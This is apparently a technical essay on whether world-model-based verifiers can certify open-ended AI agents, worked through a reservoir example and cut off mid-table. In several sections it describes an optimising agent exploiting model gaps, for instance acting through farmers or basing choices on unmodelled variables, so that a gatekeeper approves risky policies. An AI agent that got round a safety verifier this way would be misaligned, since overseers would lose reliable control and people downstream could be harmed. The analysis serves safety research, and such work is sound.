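*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, published by Google DeepMind in December 2025, is one of the most extensive comparisons between a learned world model and reality. The researchers adapted Veo, a video-generation model, to show what a two-armed robot's cameras would see after a given series of movements. They ran eight versions of a robot policy inside it on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag, and compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

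The video model ranked the eight versions accurately in familiar scenes. The researchers then tested the best version with a changed background, small or large distracting objects, or an unfamiliar object to handle. Across these conditions, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The ranking error was 0.06. This is the average, across conditions, of the largest real difference in success that the model ranked the wrong way round for each condition. Both figures are encouraging, though they come from a handful of conditions.

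The researchers also used the video model to find unsafe behaviours before anyone saw them on a real robot. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop that had a pair of scissors lying on it when told to close the laptop. The researchers reproduced both behaviours on a real robot, using props.

These results support using the model to compare policies and look for hazards. They offer less support for a certificate, which needs an accurate estimate of absolute risk. Predicted success rates were consistently too low, which a correlation can't reveal, because it would still be a perfect 1 if the model halved every success rate. Underestimating success doesn't necessarily mean overestimating danger either, since a robot can fail harmlessly or hurt someone while succeeding at its task. Each run lasted only eight seconds, and objects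 sometimes appeared from nowhere in the generated videos. Nobody had optimised the policies against the video model, so the trials didn't test it under the kind of selection that misled Ha and Schmidhuber's controller.

### The gap that researchers rarely measure

In a June 2026 position paper, *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues found that this omission is typical. They sorted tests of world models into eight levels by how directly each test shows that a model supports good decisions. Tests at the lowest level check whether a generated video looks realistic. Tests at the second-highest level check whether the model ranks a fixed set of policies correctly, as in the Veo study, and tests at the highest level check whether using the model leads to better decisions. A correct ranking of fixed policies is weaker evidence because an optimiser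 can move into situations that none of those policies reached.

They propose a simple measure of the danger, the exploitability gap. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy an optimiser finds by using the model, $\hat J$ is its score inside the model and $J$ is its score in reality, then

$$\text{gap} = \hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi).$$

For Ha and Schmidhuber's controllers, the gap was 1,893 at the lowest temperature and −174 at the best-performing one. Yu and colleagues looked at roughly forty recent papers that use world models to train or judge policies. About a dozen reported how well the model ranked fixed policies, but essentially none reported the gap. Yu and colleagues counted from their own tables of published results and did not check every appendix, so they may have missed a few.

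The gap is harder to measure for harm than for a game score. Engineers would have to let the agent search for the plans that score best in the model and then carry them out. Yu and colleagues suggest running a safe subset of those plans, or using a trusted simulator in place of the real world. For the dam, choosing a safe subset requires knowing which plans are safe, and a simulator could settle the matter only if it were itself adequate for plans that an optimiser chose.

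The choice of score also matters. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that two situations can look the same to a model that predicts reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe. For example, a dam model could predict the water supply perfectly for both a sound gate and a worn one, and show no gap until the worn gate jammed. The engineers would need to measure the gap separately for predicted overflows.

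To make such tests comparable, Yu and colleagues ask researchers to declare a "decision contract" for each model that lists the tasks, the kind of policy, the available actions, the time horizon and the decisions the model is meant to support. This is close to Parker's context of use. The reservoir engineers can fill in most of the contract today, but the entry for the kind of policy has to cover whatever the agent comes up with next.

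## Can the purpose be stated broadly enough in advance?

The engineers have to specify the kind of policy in the contract before the agent has chosen its policies. They could list the conditions they have in mind, or describe the effects that matter and require the model to cover them all. They could also ask the model for something easier than a probability, or replace one broad purpose with many narrow ones.

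### Listing the contexts

Makers of medical devices have an established way of stating what a model is for. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set it out in *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), a standard usually called V&V 40. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends a similar procedure in its 2023 guidance on models in device submissions, and in January 2025 it proposed much the same steps for AI models that support decisions about drugs.

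The developer first states the question of interest, for example whether a new hip implant will withstand ten years of walking. Next comes the context of use, which sets out the model's role and scope in answering that question, including what other evidence the decision will draw on. The developer then assesses the model risk, which rises with the model's influence on the decision and with the harm a wrong decision could do. A higher risk calls for stronger evidence. For the reservoir, the statement might look like this:

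| Part | Statement for the reservoir |
|---|---|
| Question of interest | Does the proposed gate policy keep the risk of an overflow within a year below one in a thousand? |
| Role of the model | The verifier chains the table's daily probabilities and approves or rejects the policy on that basis alone |
| Actions | One of four gate settings each morning, in combinations of level and setting that the log contains at least 30 times |
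| Circumstances | Rainfall, farmers' demand and the state of the gates resemble those of the past ten years |
| Model risk | High, because nothing else informs the verdict and a wrong approval could cause a flood |

This is already useful. An engineer who reads it knows that the certificate doesn't cover fully open gates at level 3, and a simple lookup can reject that action. But some of the agent's other options are harder to catch:

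| What the agent does | What falls outside the statement | When the engineers can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the gates fully at level 3 | The combination of level and setting | Before approval |
| Sends the farmers a message | The action | Before approval, if the message has to pass the verifier |
| Swings the gates between closed and fully open for a week | The state of the gates, once the motors overheat | Perhaps only when a gate jams |
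| Releases little water every spring | Farmers' demand, once they change their crops | Months later, if anyone measures demand |

In the last two cases, the agent takes only listed actions, which the engineers have approved, but those actions change the circumstances and so take the agent outside the stated context.

Lists work better for automated vehicles. Their developers specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as motorways in dry weather below a certain speed. A car can detect rain or the end of a motorway, and its driving doesn't cause either. But Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of how such a domain can change. If a car drives a million miles without needing its test driver to intervene, the failure rate from that test may no longer apply once people get used to automated cars and drive more aggressively around them.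 The farmers could respond similarly to the dam agent, which has more reason than a car to exploit the response because it is looking for policies that save water.

The engineers could lengthen the list by adding conditions, such as whether the motors are hot or whether the farmers are irrigating. Each new yes-or-no condition doubles the number of cases to check. With ten of them, the 36 combinations of level and setting become 36,864, but the log covers only about 3,650 days. The engineers also can only add conditions they have thought of.

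### Covering every relevant effect

A purpose can also be defined by the outcomes to be prevented, without listing the actions that might cause them. Dalrymple and colleagues do this when they require the world model to cover every potential future effect that is relevant to the safety specification. The requirement still applies when the agent thinks of something new. It also limits what the model must cover, since a model used to check for overflows can leave out fish and tourism. It would have required the engineers to include the farmers, who might not appear in an ordinary description of a dam.

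The difficulty is in telling which variables are relevant. An omitted variable is irrelevant if including it would not change the verdict on any policy the agent might adopt. To check this for farmers' demand, the engineers need a model that includes demand and shows how it affects the water level. They can build one if they suspect that demand matters, but they can't test a variable they haven't thought of.

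Dalrymple and colleagues put this requirement in their main definition, but the more formal version in their appendix omits it and does not require the model to resemble the real world. In that version, a world model is any function that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result is in a permissible range.

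If the engineers used a table in which the water level never changes, the verifier could correctly prove that no policy starting at level 6 will ever cause an overflow, and the system would meet the formal definition. Only the informal requirement, together with the paper's remarks about trusting and auditing the model, rules this out. Mathematics alone can't show that a model matches a real river, so the formal definition understandably omits this requirement, but the most important condition then has no stated test.

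One possible test is an audit. In the paper's ranking of world models by how much safety they would provide, a black-box simulator is near the bottom, and a model that human experts have fully audited is higher up. Experts can check each effect in the model, but they will notice that one is missing only if they think of it themselves. Two teams working separately could at least estimate how many effects are missing. Suppose one team lists 20 ways in which the agent could affect the risk of overflow, the other lists 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 60% of the effects on the first team's list. If its 15 effects are also 60% of all the effects, there are 25 in total. The teams listed 23 between them, so they missed two. This estimate assumes that the second team was as likely to find an effect the first team missed as one the first team found. That is doubtful if both teams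 consist of hydrologists and the missing effect involves crops.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using narrow AI systems to look for gaps and produce counterexamples. These systems could find effects that both teams missed. Like the test that refuted the Pulse simulator, however, this search can show that a model fails the requirement but not that it meets it.

Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. Such proofs might one day be possible for the water and the concrete, but nobody has comparable laws for farmers. The top level needs no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Engineers could prove at this level that a program outputs only the four gate settings, but not that the dam never overflows, since some possible worlds have enough rain to flood any dam.

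A broader specification also makes more effects relevant. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many kinds of facts, so the world model would have to be very detailed. Similarly, if the engineers replaced "no overflow" with "no serious harm to anyone downstream", they would also have to model drinking water, harvests and river traffic.

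### Asking only what is possible

If engineers can't show that a model gives accurate probabilities, they might still show that it identifies things that could happen. Katzav (2025) restates and defends this approach to climate models in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*.

Katzav argues that scientists usually can't tell what a climate model's successes and failures imply about its uncertain predictions, because their main tool for making such judgements is the model itself. Comparing many models doesn't solve this, because models can agree on a result through shared assumptions. A probability based on their agreement may therefore be wrong by an unknown amount. Describing outcomes only as possible avoids this particular mistake, because if one model shows that an outcome is fully possible, agreement from nine others doesn't make it more possible.

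The proposal depends on what counts as possible. If anything that current knowledge doesn't exclude counts as possible, decision-makers will have far too many possibilities to consider, including many they know nothing about. If a possible outcome has to be consistent with everything anyone knows, scientists will never finish checking. Under Katzav's definition, which lies between these, an outcome is possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with at least approximate knowledge of the basic circumstances and mechanisms in that area. To establish this, scientists have to show that something like those circumstances and mechanisms could bring the outcome about.

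This approach would help with the farmers. The engineers can't say how likely the farmers are to stop irrigating, but they know enough about farming to say that it could happen. They could check whether the dam would be safe even if the farmers took no water. Parker's reply to Katzav, that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, applies here. The engineers' model may be adequate for showing what would happen without irrigation, even if it isn't adequate for predicting how often the farmers will stop.

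A model that reveals possibilities well has outputs that really could happen, but a safety certificate also requires the converse, that every dangerous outcome that could happen is among the model's outputs. Katzav's own example shows the difference. Climate scientists take seriously the possibility that a major system of Atlantic currents will collapse. The leading climate models of about 2010 could simulate a collapse this century only when the amount of fresh water entering the ocean was about ten times the best estimates of the amount that had caused past collapses. At the time, nobody had a well-supported estimate of how much this flaw affected the models' predictions. Anyone who relied on those models alone to list the dangers could have left out the collapse.

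The specification also contains a number. An extreme storm could make almost any dam overflow, so a verifier that rejected every policy with a possible overflow would reject them all. Dethier (2023), in *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models*, argues that possibilities can't replace probabilities in general, though they may be preferable in some cases. According to Katzav, one of Dethier's complaints is that the possibilist approach gives no information about extremes, whereas a probability distribution fitted to many models at least gives them some weight. Katzav answers that such a distribution is misleading when the models share the same flaws. Both points apply to the dam. The engineers need a probability because the limit of one in a thousand concerns an extreme, but a missing variable could make their estimate badly wrong.

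The agent's newest plans raise another problem. Katzav distinguishes events known to be rare, such as a supervolcano eruption, from events that may not be possible at all. For example, the evidence is still limited and conflicting on whether Antarctic ice cliffs could collapse rapidly enough to add substantially to sea levels by 2100. Katzav would have researchers study some of these uncertain possibilities before decision-makers act on them. That is sensible for climate policy, because people can't prepare for everything. But when an agent proposes something nobody has tried, most of what could go wrong may be this uncertain, and a gatekeeper that waited for better evidence before acting on these possibilities would approve the plan in the meantime. It could instead reject any plan with such uncertain effects, but that would rule out much of what the agent was meant to discover.

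### Many narrow purposes

In a reply to critics, Ammann defends a more modest aim. Ammann thinks the approach works best in areas that scientists understand well and where chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is so open that specifying safety formally seems intractable. Ammann also excludes from its scope any AI system that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Each application would be narrow, but people could build many with the same tools and procedures, and together they could cover a lot of valuable work.

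This helps evaluation because the engineers of each application can write a short statement of its context and test the model against it. They don't need one model that covers grids, medicines and farming, and a mistake in one model doesn't automatically invalidate the others.

Ammann also sees a poor fit where results depend on individual people, unless something like the law of large numbers makes them predictable as a group. Suppose each of 500 farmers irrigates in a given month with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. On average 400 will irrigate, and in about 95% of months the number will be between 382 and 418. The engineers can then predict total demand well without knowing anything about individual farmers. But the farmers' decisions are no longer independent if they all react to the same low river. If the agent's spring releases lead most of them to change crops, the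 number irrigating could fall to 100, which would be practically impossible if they decided independently.

Separate applications can also affect one another. Suppose the dam supplies hydroelectric power and a second agent manages the grid. The dam's certificate assumes that demand for power follows its past pattern, and the grid's certificate assumes the same about the supply of water. If the grid agent finds a cheaper schedule that uses far more hydropower on winter evenings, both assumptions could fail, even though each agent stays within its own list of actions. With 20 applications, there are 190 such pairs. Dalrymple anticipated these links in the original thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme and called for models that could work together across domains. One example was a lockdown during an epidemic, which changes demand on the power grid. But as engineers connect more models to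 capture these effects, they move back towards the single broad model that the narrow strategy was meant to avoid.

The strategy also narrows the agent's job. A system that can only schedule deliveries may be open-ended within that task and still raise a manageable range of questions. The strategy doesn't provide a certificate for an agent that can move freely between tasks, so it works only if someone can keep the agent within its application.

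### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed course

Dalrymple's thesis gave the gatekeeper a broad task, but only within a given application. The gatekeeper had to "fully understand the real-world interactions and consequences" of an AI agent and keep the agent within agreed limits. The programme planned to demonstrate this in at least one area, such as balancing electricity grids or optimising clinical trials.

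ARIA stopped the selection process for that organisation because Dalrymple had come to expect general-purpose AI models to gain many of the needed abilities soon anyway, and thought the process would more likely than not end without a winner. ARIA moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, but let existing projects finish as scheduled. One reason it gave was that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. With international agreement on gatekeepers looking less likely, Ammann's thesis of May 2026 turned the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

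By early December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A threat model lists what an attacker can and can't do, so it serves as a context of use for secure software. Another team attacks each system to test it.

ARIA's stated reasons for the change don't include a broad purpose being impossible to state, so the change isn't evidence that it is. But the change means the programme is now testing the easier case, because people designed the computers that software runs on and can describe them far more exactly than a river basin. Ammann points to an earlier US defence programme, HACMS, whose formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter.

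Dalrymple and colleagues note that some formally verified systems have still been hacked through the physical properties of their hardware. They cite research on Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. A proof about software normally assumes that memory keeps what the program stored there. Rowhammer breaks that assumption even though every read may be permitted, just as every gate setting was permitted in the week when the motors overheated.

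The programme still aims to expand into energy, transport and other physical systems as its tools improve. For scientific models with uncertain causes, such as climate or epidemic models, verification may have to check for consistency instead of correctness, according to the 2026 thesis. This also lowers the requirement, and it has a similar limit, since a reservoir model can be consistent and still leave out the farmers.

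### A list or a blank cheque

If the engineers certify the model for a list of situations and actions, they can gather evidence for each item and know what they have promised. But an open-ended agent can ask the model about situations and actions that aren't on the list.

Certifying the model for "whatever the agent does" covers every new policy, but it may commit the certifiers to far more than they intended. An agent that can write to anyone could affect the water level through farming, politics or the market for spare parts, and it isn't clear where, or whether, the list of things the model must get right would end.

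## Does covering every reachable action require a correct model of everything?

A model as small as the reservoir's table has a finite number of things to get right, and engineers can count them. The table has a row of ten probabilities for each of the 40 combinations of level and setting. Each row adds up to 1, so nine of its probabilities determine the tenth, which leaves 360 free numbers in all. How many of them must be correct depends on which policies the model must cover and what it must predict about them.

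### Questions about tomorrow

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents with limited memory to model only what they need for planning. They call two models value equivalent, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if both give the same average for every function one step later under every policy. A function here assigns a number to each state. The simplest one for the dam is 1 at level 10 and 0 elsewhere, and its average is the probability of an overflow tomorrow. If $p$ stands for the real dam's probabilities and $m$ for the model's, and the rewards are known, the model is value equivalent to the real dam when

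$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{s'} m(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

for every level $s$, every policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every function $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$.

Adding policies or functions can only shrink the class of models that pass, and when all policies and all functions are included, only the true model passes.

Covering all the policies is surprisingly cheap. Four are enough, each using one gate setting at every level, because any other policy's prediction is a weighted average of theirs. If engineers cover these four for a single function, they place one condition on each row, which fixes 40 numbers and leaves 320 free. (The function mustn't be constant, since every model gets the average of a constant right.) Each further independent function fixes another 40:

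| Independent functions covered | Numbers fixed | Numbers left free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 320 |
| 2 | 80 | 280 |
| 5 | 200 | 160 |
| 9 | 360 | 0 |

A model can therefore cover every gate setting at every level, tried or untried, and still be wrong about nearly everything except overflow tomorrow. For example, suppose that with the gates closed at level 6, the water really has a 1% chance of overflowing by morning and otherwise rises to level 7. A model that gives the same 1% chance but predicts that the water otherwise falls to level 2 is adequate for this purpose. The model would have to be correct if it had to cover every question about tomorrow, not just overflow.

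The model that fits the data best may even be the wrong choice. Grimm and colleagues prove this with a crude kind of model that has one adjustable number per row, the chance that the state stays the same, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other states. Suppose water at level 6 stays there on 55% of days and overflows on 1%. The best fit sets the adjustable number to 55%, which gives each of the other nine levels, including overflow, 5%. This overstates the risk of overflow fivefold. Setting the number to 91% gives the correct overflow risk of 1%, but greatly overstates how often the water stays at level 6.

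### Questions about a year

The dam's specification limits the risk of overflow over a year, so it matters whether the water goes to level 7 or level 2. The verifier weights each of tomorrow's possible levels by the risk of overflow over the remaining days, so it needs more from each row than the chance of an overflow tomorrow.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) defines a standard for such long-run questions. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if it gives the correct long-run value of each policy in the set, from every state. Value usually means total future reward, with each reward multiplied by $\gamma$ for every day of delay. We can apply the definition to safety by making the reward one point of harm when the dam first overflows and zero at all other times. The value is then the probability that the dam overflows before the certificate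 ends, if the certificate has a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending each day. With $\gamma = 364/365$, the certificate lasts a year on average. We write $h_\pi(s)$ for this probability under policy $\pi$, starting from level $s$.

The model may be wrong about individual days as long as it gets all these risks right. A result in the paper, Proposition 2, makes it possible to say how wrong. It implies that a model is proper value equivalent exactly when, for each covered policy, it correctly predicts tomorrow's average of that policy's own risk function. For a policy without randomness that uses setting $a$ at level $s$, this means

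$$\sum_{s'} \big[m(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\big]\, h_\pi(s') = 0.$$

Each row therefore has to give the right averages only for the risk functions of policies that use that setting at that level, and for weighted sums of those functions (their span). Errors that don't affect these averages don't affect any covered risk.

### Leaving out one policy

A much smaller dam makes the condition easier to see. It has three levels: low, high and overflow. Open gates hold the water where it is. With closed gates, there is a 50% chance each day that it rises one level. A flawed model gets one thing wrong, which is that closed gates at the low level never let the water rise. These are the risks of an overflow within ten days, starting from low:

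| Gates at low | Gates at high | Real risk | Risk in the flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | 0% | 0% |
| Closed | Open | 0% | 0% |
| Open | Closed | 0% | 0% |
| Closed | Closed | 98.9% | 0% |

The flawed model is exactly right about three of the four policies, and it is right about all four from the high level. If the engineers leave the last policy out of the covered set, the definition does not rule this model out.

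Grimm and colleagues make the same point about planning. If the covered set omits only the single optimal policy, a model that passes for all the others may lead a planner to a worse policy. For a gatekeeper, the danger is that the agent adopts the omitted policy.

A model that gives the correct risk for all four policies can still be wrong about how the water behaves. In a different flawed model, opening the gates at high lets the water fall back to low, when in reality it stays at high. This model gives the correct risk for all four policies because none of them opens the gates at high on one day and closes them at high on another. Suppose instead that the agent opens the gates at low and tosses a coin each day at high. The real risk within ten days, starting from high, is 94%, but the model gives 33%. Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, a model can be right about every policy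 without randomness and wrong about one that randomises. An agent that opened and closed the gates on alternate days would expose the same error.

In practice, learned models may cover much less. DeepMind's MuZero mastered Go, chess and a large set of Atari video games by planning with a model it had learned. Grimm and colleagues show that, under a smoothness assumption, MuZero's training pushes the model towards being right about just the policy the program is currently following. When they also trained the model on past policies, the median score across 57 Atari games improved modestly. A model trained in MuZero's original way could support only the narrow kind of certificate, which covers the current policy.

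### When the right risks force the right table

In the ten-level reservoir, getting every risk right can require a model to be correct in every row that matters. The rows for level 10 don't matter, because by then the harm has happened. The other 36 rows contain 324 free numbers, and linear algebra gives a simple condition under which all of them must be correct.

One example is the row for closed gates at level 6. Engineers can start with a policy that closes the gates there and change its setting at one of the other eight safe levels. If this alters the risk, the change from each starting point is proportional to how often the water would visit that level from there. No such pattern is a combination of the patterns for other levels. So if the engineers can alter the risk at each of the eight levels in turn, the original policy and its eight variants have nine independent risk functions.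 These give nine conditions on the row, and the rule that probabilities add up to 1 gives a tenth. The row has ten entries, so the conditions determine them all.

At a real dam, the gate setting probably matters at least slightly at every level. A model that gives exactly the right long-run risk for every policy would then need a completely correct table, even though the purpose mentions only overflow. Nine well-chosen policies per row constrain the table as much as all the million or so policies do, so leaving out one policy usually makes no difference in a reservoir of this size. Leaving one out mattered in the small dam because there were so few policies.

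Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, study when the long-run values of actions reveal how a world works. They prove that a single goal isn't always enough. For any number of states from four upwards, there are worlds whose transition probabilities can't be determined even from the exact value of every action under every policy and every discount factor. But with at least as many goals as states, the values determine the probabilities for almost any choice of goals, even with just one policy per goal.

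For the reservoir, that would mean ten different harms or benefits that depend on the water level. Fewer are enough if the level can't change much in a day. When each action has at most $N$ possible next states and the engineers know which they are, almost any choice of $N-1$ goals is enough. If the water can only fall one level, stay the same or rise one level, two goals would do. Broad purposes that engineers might write to avoid listing actions, such as "no serious harm to anyone downstream", therefore come closer to requiring a fully correct model.

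### What the model can safely leave out

"Correct in full" still refers only to the variables in the table. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model can ignore everything else if the omitted variables don't affect the value of any covered policy. They consider a state with two parts, $x$ and $y$, where the value of every covered policy depends only on $x$. They then construct a model that predicts $x$ correctly and freezes $y$ at an arbitrary value. This model is wrong about $y$ nearly all the time, yet it gives the right value for every covered policy. There is one such model for each value of $y$, so several models still give the right values, however many policies the engineers add whose value depends only on $x$.

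At the dam, $x$ could be the water level and $y$ whether the fish are spawning. Spawning doesn't affect the water level, so a model in which the fish never spawn is adequate for predicting overflow.

The agent can change this without touching the fish. Suppose it starts closing the gates during the month when the fish spawn, so that fast water won't wash their eggs away. The dam's risk is 0.005% in an ordinary month and 2% in a month with closed gates. In the model the fish never spawn, so the gates never stay closed, and the verifier calculates a risk of about 0.06% for the year, within the 0.1% limit. The real risk is about 2%. The river works as before, but the risk now depends on $y$ because the policy does. This policy therefore violates the theorem's condition, which has to hold for every covered policy.

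A verifier could refuse any policy that refers to a variable the model lacks or treats as constant. That works if the policy is a readable rule. If the policy is a neural network that takes camera images of the river as input, people may not notice that its choices depend on the fish.

An ignored variable can also start to matter because a new policy changes it, as the farmers' demand for water shows. If none of the human operators' policies would have changed how much water the farmers took, a model that held their demand constant would have given the right risk for all of those policies. The agent's spring releases do change that demand, so the model again fails because the set of policies has grown.

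The model has to be correct only about whatever can alter the risk under some policy the agent might adopt. For an agent that only sets the gates according to the water level, that means the 324 numbers. An agent that reads the news and writes to farmers might base its gate settings on any variable it can observe, so the model may have to be correct about almost everything.

### Small errors over many days

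No model of a real river gets every probability exactly right, so the engineers also need to know how much small errors matter. In 2002 the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a bound on this, called the simulation lemma. Let $\epsilon$ be the model's largest error in the probability of any event on the next day, for any level and gate setting. The lemma uses $\epsilon$ to limit how wrong the model can be about the long-run value of a policy.

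The limit is loose. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that it grows with the square of the planning horizon. Suppose the verifier estimates how many of the next 1,000 days the town will be short of water. With $\epsilon$ at 1%, a standard version of the lemma limits the error to 4,995 days, which is no help because the error can't exceed 1,000 days anyway.

The cause of this absurdity, according to Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, is that the usual proof lets the model misplace another $\epsilon$ of probability every day, even after it has misplaced all there is. They track how much the model's prediction and reality still overlap instead. Each day at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the overlap survives, so after $n$ days at least

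$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

is left. This brings the worst error in the water-shortage example down to 900 days. The bound on misranked policies in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* builds on this result.

For a harm that happens once, such as an overflow, the predicted risk over $n$ days can differ from the real one by at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$:

| Days | Overlap left if $\epsilon = 0.001$ | Largest error in the risk if $\epsilon = 0.001$ | Largest error if $\epsilon$ is one in a million |
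|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.1 points | 0.0001 points |
| 30 | 97% | 3 points | 0.003 points |
| 365 | 69% | 31 points | 0.04 points |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63 points | 0.1 points |

Dalrymple and colleagues' guarantee has the same formula, but its $\epsilon$ is the probability that the model is wrong on a given day, whereas here the model may be slightly wrong every day.

Nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the errors. Lobel and Parr prove this with a two-state world, which can be pictured as a dam. The model predicts that the water will always stay at a safe level, but the real dam has a 0.1% chance of overflowing each day. The model's prediction for the next day is never off by more than 0.1 percentage points, yet over 1,000 days it predicts no risk when the real risk is 63%. The daily errors accumulate because the model always underestimates the risk and an overflow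 can't be undone.

To keep the error in the yearly risk below 0.05 percentage points, half the dam's limit of 0.1%, the engineers would need $\epsilon$ below about 1.4 in a million for every row. Ten years of daily records can't establish that, even leaving aside the number of tests required.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved the same bound in the language of formal verification. Their version applies to any yes-or-no property of an $n$-day history, such as "the water never spends three days running above level 8". *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) restates the bound and again shows that it is tight. It also covers the reservoir engineers' grouping of continuous water levels into the table's ten bands, which means $\epsilon$ has to include the error from treating every level within a band alike.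 The engineers also have to define closeness carefully. Bian and Abate show that under a weaker definition from earlier work, systems that differ by an arbitrarily small amount in a single step can have almost completely different chances of reaching some state within two steps.

They also restate the bound as a guessing game. Someone tosses a coin to choose between the real system and the model, and an observer sees one history and guesses which one produced it. With $\epsilon$ at 0.001, even the best observer is right at most 50.05% of the time after one day, but this could rise to 82% after 1,000 days. An error may therefore be very hard to detect in a single day and still matter a great deal over the life of a certificate.

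### Errors count where the agent goes

These bounds assume the worst in every row on every day. The actual error in a risk estimate can be much smaller, and an exact formula shows what it depends on. Let $\hat h_k$ be the model's estimate of the risk over $k$ days under some policy, and $h_k$ the real risk. Then

$$\hat h_n(s_0) - h_n(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s'} \big(m(s' \mid s_t,a_t) - p(s' \mid s_t,a_t)\big)\,\hat h_{n-t-1}(s')\Big],$$

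where the average is over the levels and settings that come up when the agent follows the policy at the real dam. An error in a row counts only as far as it shifts the predicted risk, and it counts as often as the agent uses that row.

Suppose the earlier error about closed gates at level 9 makes the estimated risk 0.01 percentage points too low each time the combination comes up. The human operators used it on four days in ten years, so the error averages 0.004 points a year, which the engineers can ignore. With the same table, an agent that uses the combination one day in four does so about 91 times a year, which makes the estimate about 0.9 points too low, nine times the entire limit.

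*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the lemma with separate terms for the model's average error on its training data and for how far the policy under evaluation departs from the policy that produced the data. Engineers can shrink the first term by building a better model from the same data. The second term depends on the agent, and for an open-ended agent it may keep growing.

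The lemma doesn't require tomorrow to depend only on today. Ni and colleagues prove a version for agents that base their choices on the whole past. *Memphis* (2026) is a simulated task in which AI agents send messages, make payments and arrange deliveries. It uses a version in which the world may also depend on the whole past, as the dam does when its gate motors overheat. The sum then runs over histories instead of levels, and a model has far more histories than levels to get right.

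*Memphis* uses this result to decide where its simulator has to be accurate. It builds the simulator from the situations that one AI model reached when attempting the task in the real world, because errors in those situations would affect that model's score most. It warns that scores may therefore be less reliable for an agent from another model family, which may rely more on facts that the designers had to fill in from a plausible range.

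## How much testing would questions not yet known require?

If engineers can't tell which situations a future agent will bring about, they could try to learn enough in advance to cover all of them. Researchers in reinforcement learning have worked out how much exploration this takes in a simplified case, where a learner gathers data about a world before anyone sets a goal. Engineers could instead test each new kind of question when it comes up, and use basic statistics to calculate how much testing that requires.

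### Exploring before anyone sets a goal

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides reinforcement learning into two phases. In the first, a learner tries actions and records what follows, but receives no reward. In the second, it can no longer act. It is given a reward function, which may be chosen to be as difficult as possible, and must find a nearly optimal policy from its records alone. The paper counts how many runs the learner needs in the first phase.

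Their method starts by learning how to reach every state. For each state and each step of a run, it trains policies on an artificial reward for being in that state at that step. It then collects new runs with a mixture of these policies and estimates transition probabilities by counting the transitions it observes. It can neglect states that no policy is likely to reach, because they hardly affect any policy's total reward.

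With high probability, the finished table predicts the total reward of every policy under every reward function to within $\epsilon$. This is approximate value equivalence for all policies and all reward functions, and it would suit a verifier that must judge any policy the agent submits.

Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in a run, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the best possible costs are:

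| What the learner prepares for | Same transition probabilities at every step | Probabilities may differ between steps |
|---|---|---|
| One known goal | $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ | $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ |
| Any goal | $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ | $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$ |

Jin and colleagues' method needed up to $S^2AH^5/\epsilon^2$ runs, and they proved that no method could manage with fewer than about $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$. Later methods reduced the power of $H$ but kept the square on $S$. In February 2026, Ridel and Cohen proved in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that the $H^3$ in the bottom right of the table is unavoidable.

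The extra factor of $S$ comes from how much the learner must know about each row of the table. For one goal, it needs only a weighted average of the row, which takes the same number of observations however many entries the row has. To be ready for any goal, it needs the whole row, and the number of observations grows with the number of entries. Jin and colleagues' proof uses a world that can be pictured as rooms, each with many almost equally likely exits. Different goals reward different exits, so the learner has to measure the small differences in likelihood between the exits in every room.

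### From ten states to ten thousand

The reservoir's table is the same every day, so the left-hand column applies. If $f$ is the error as a share of the largest possible total, the costs become $SA/f^2$ for one goal and $S^2A/f^2$ for any goal. For a harm that can happen only once, such as an overflow, $f$ is the error in its probability. With $f$ at 10 percentage points, this gives:

| World | Runs for one known goal | Runs for any goal |
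|---|---|---|
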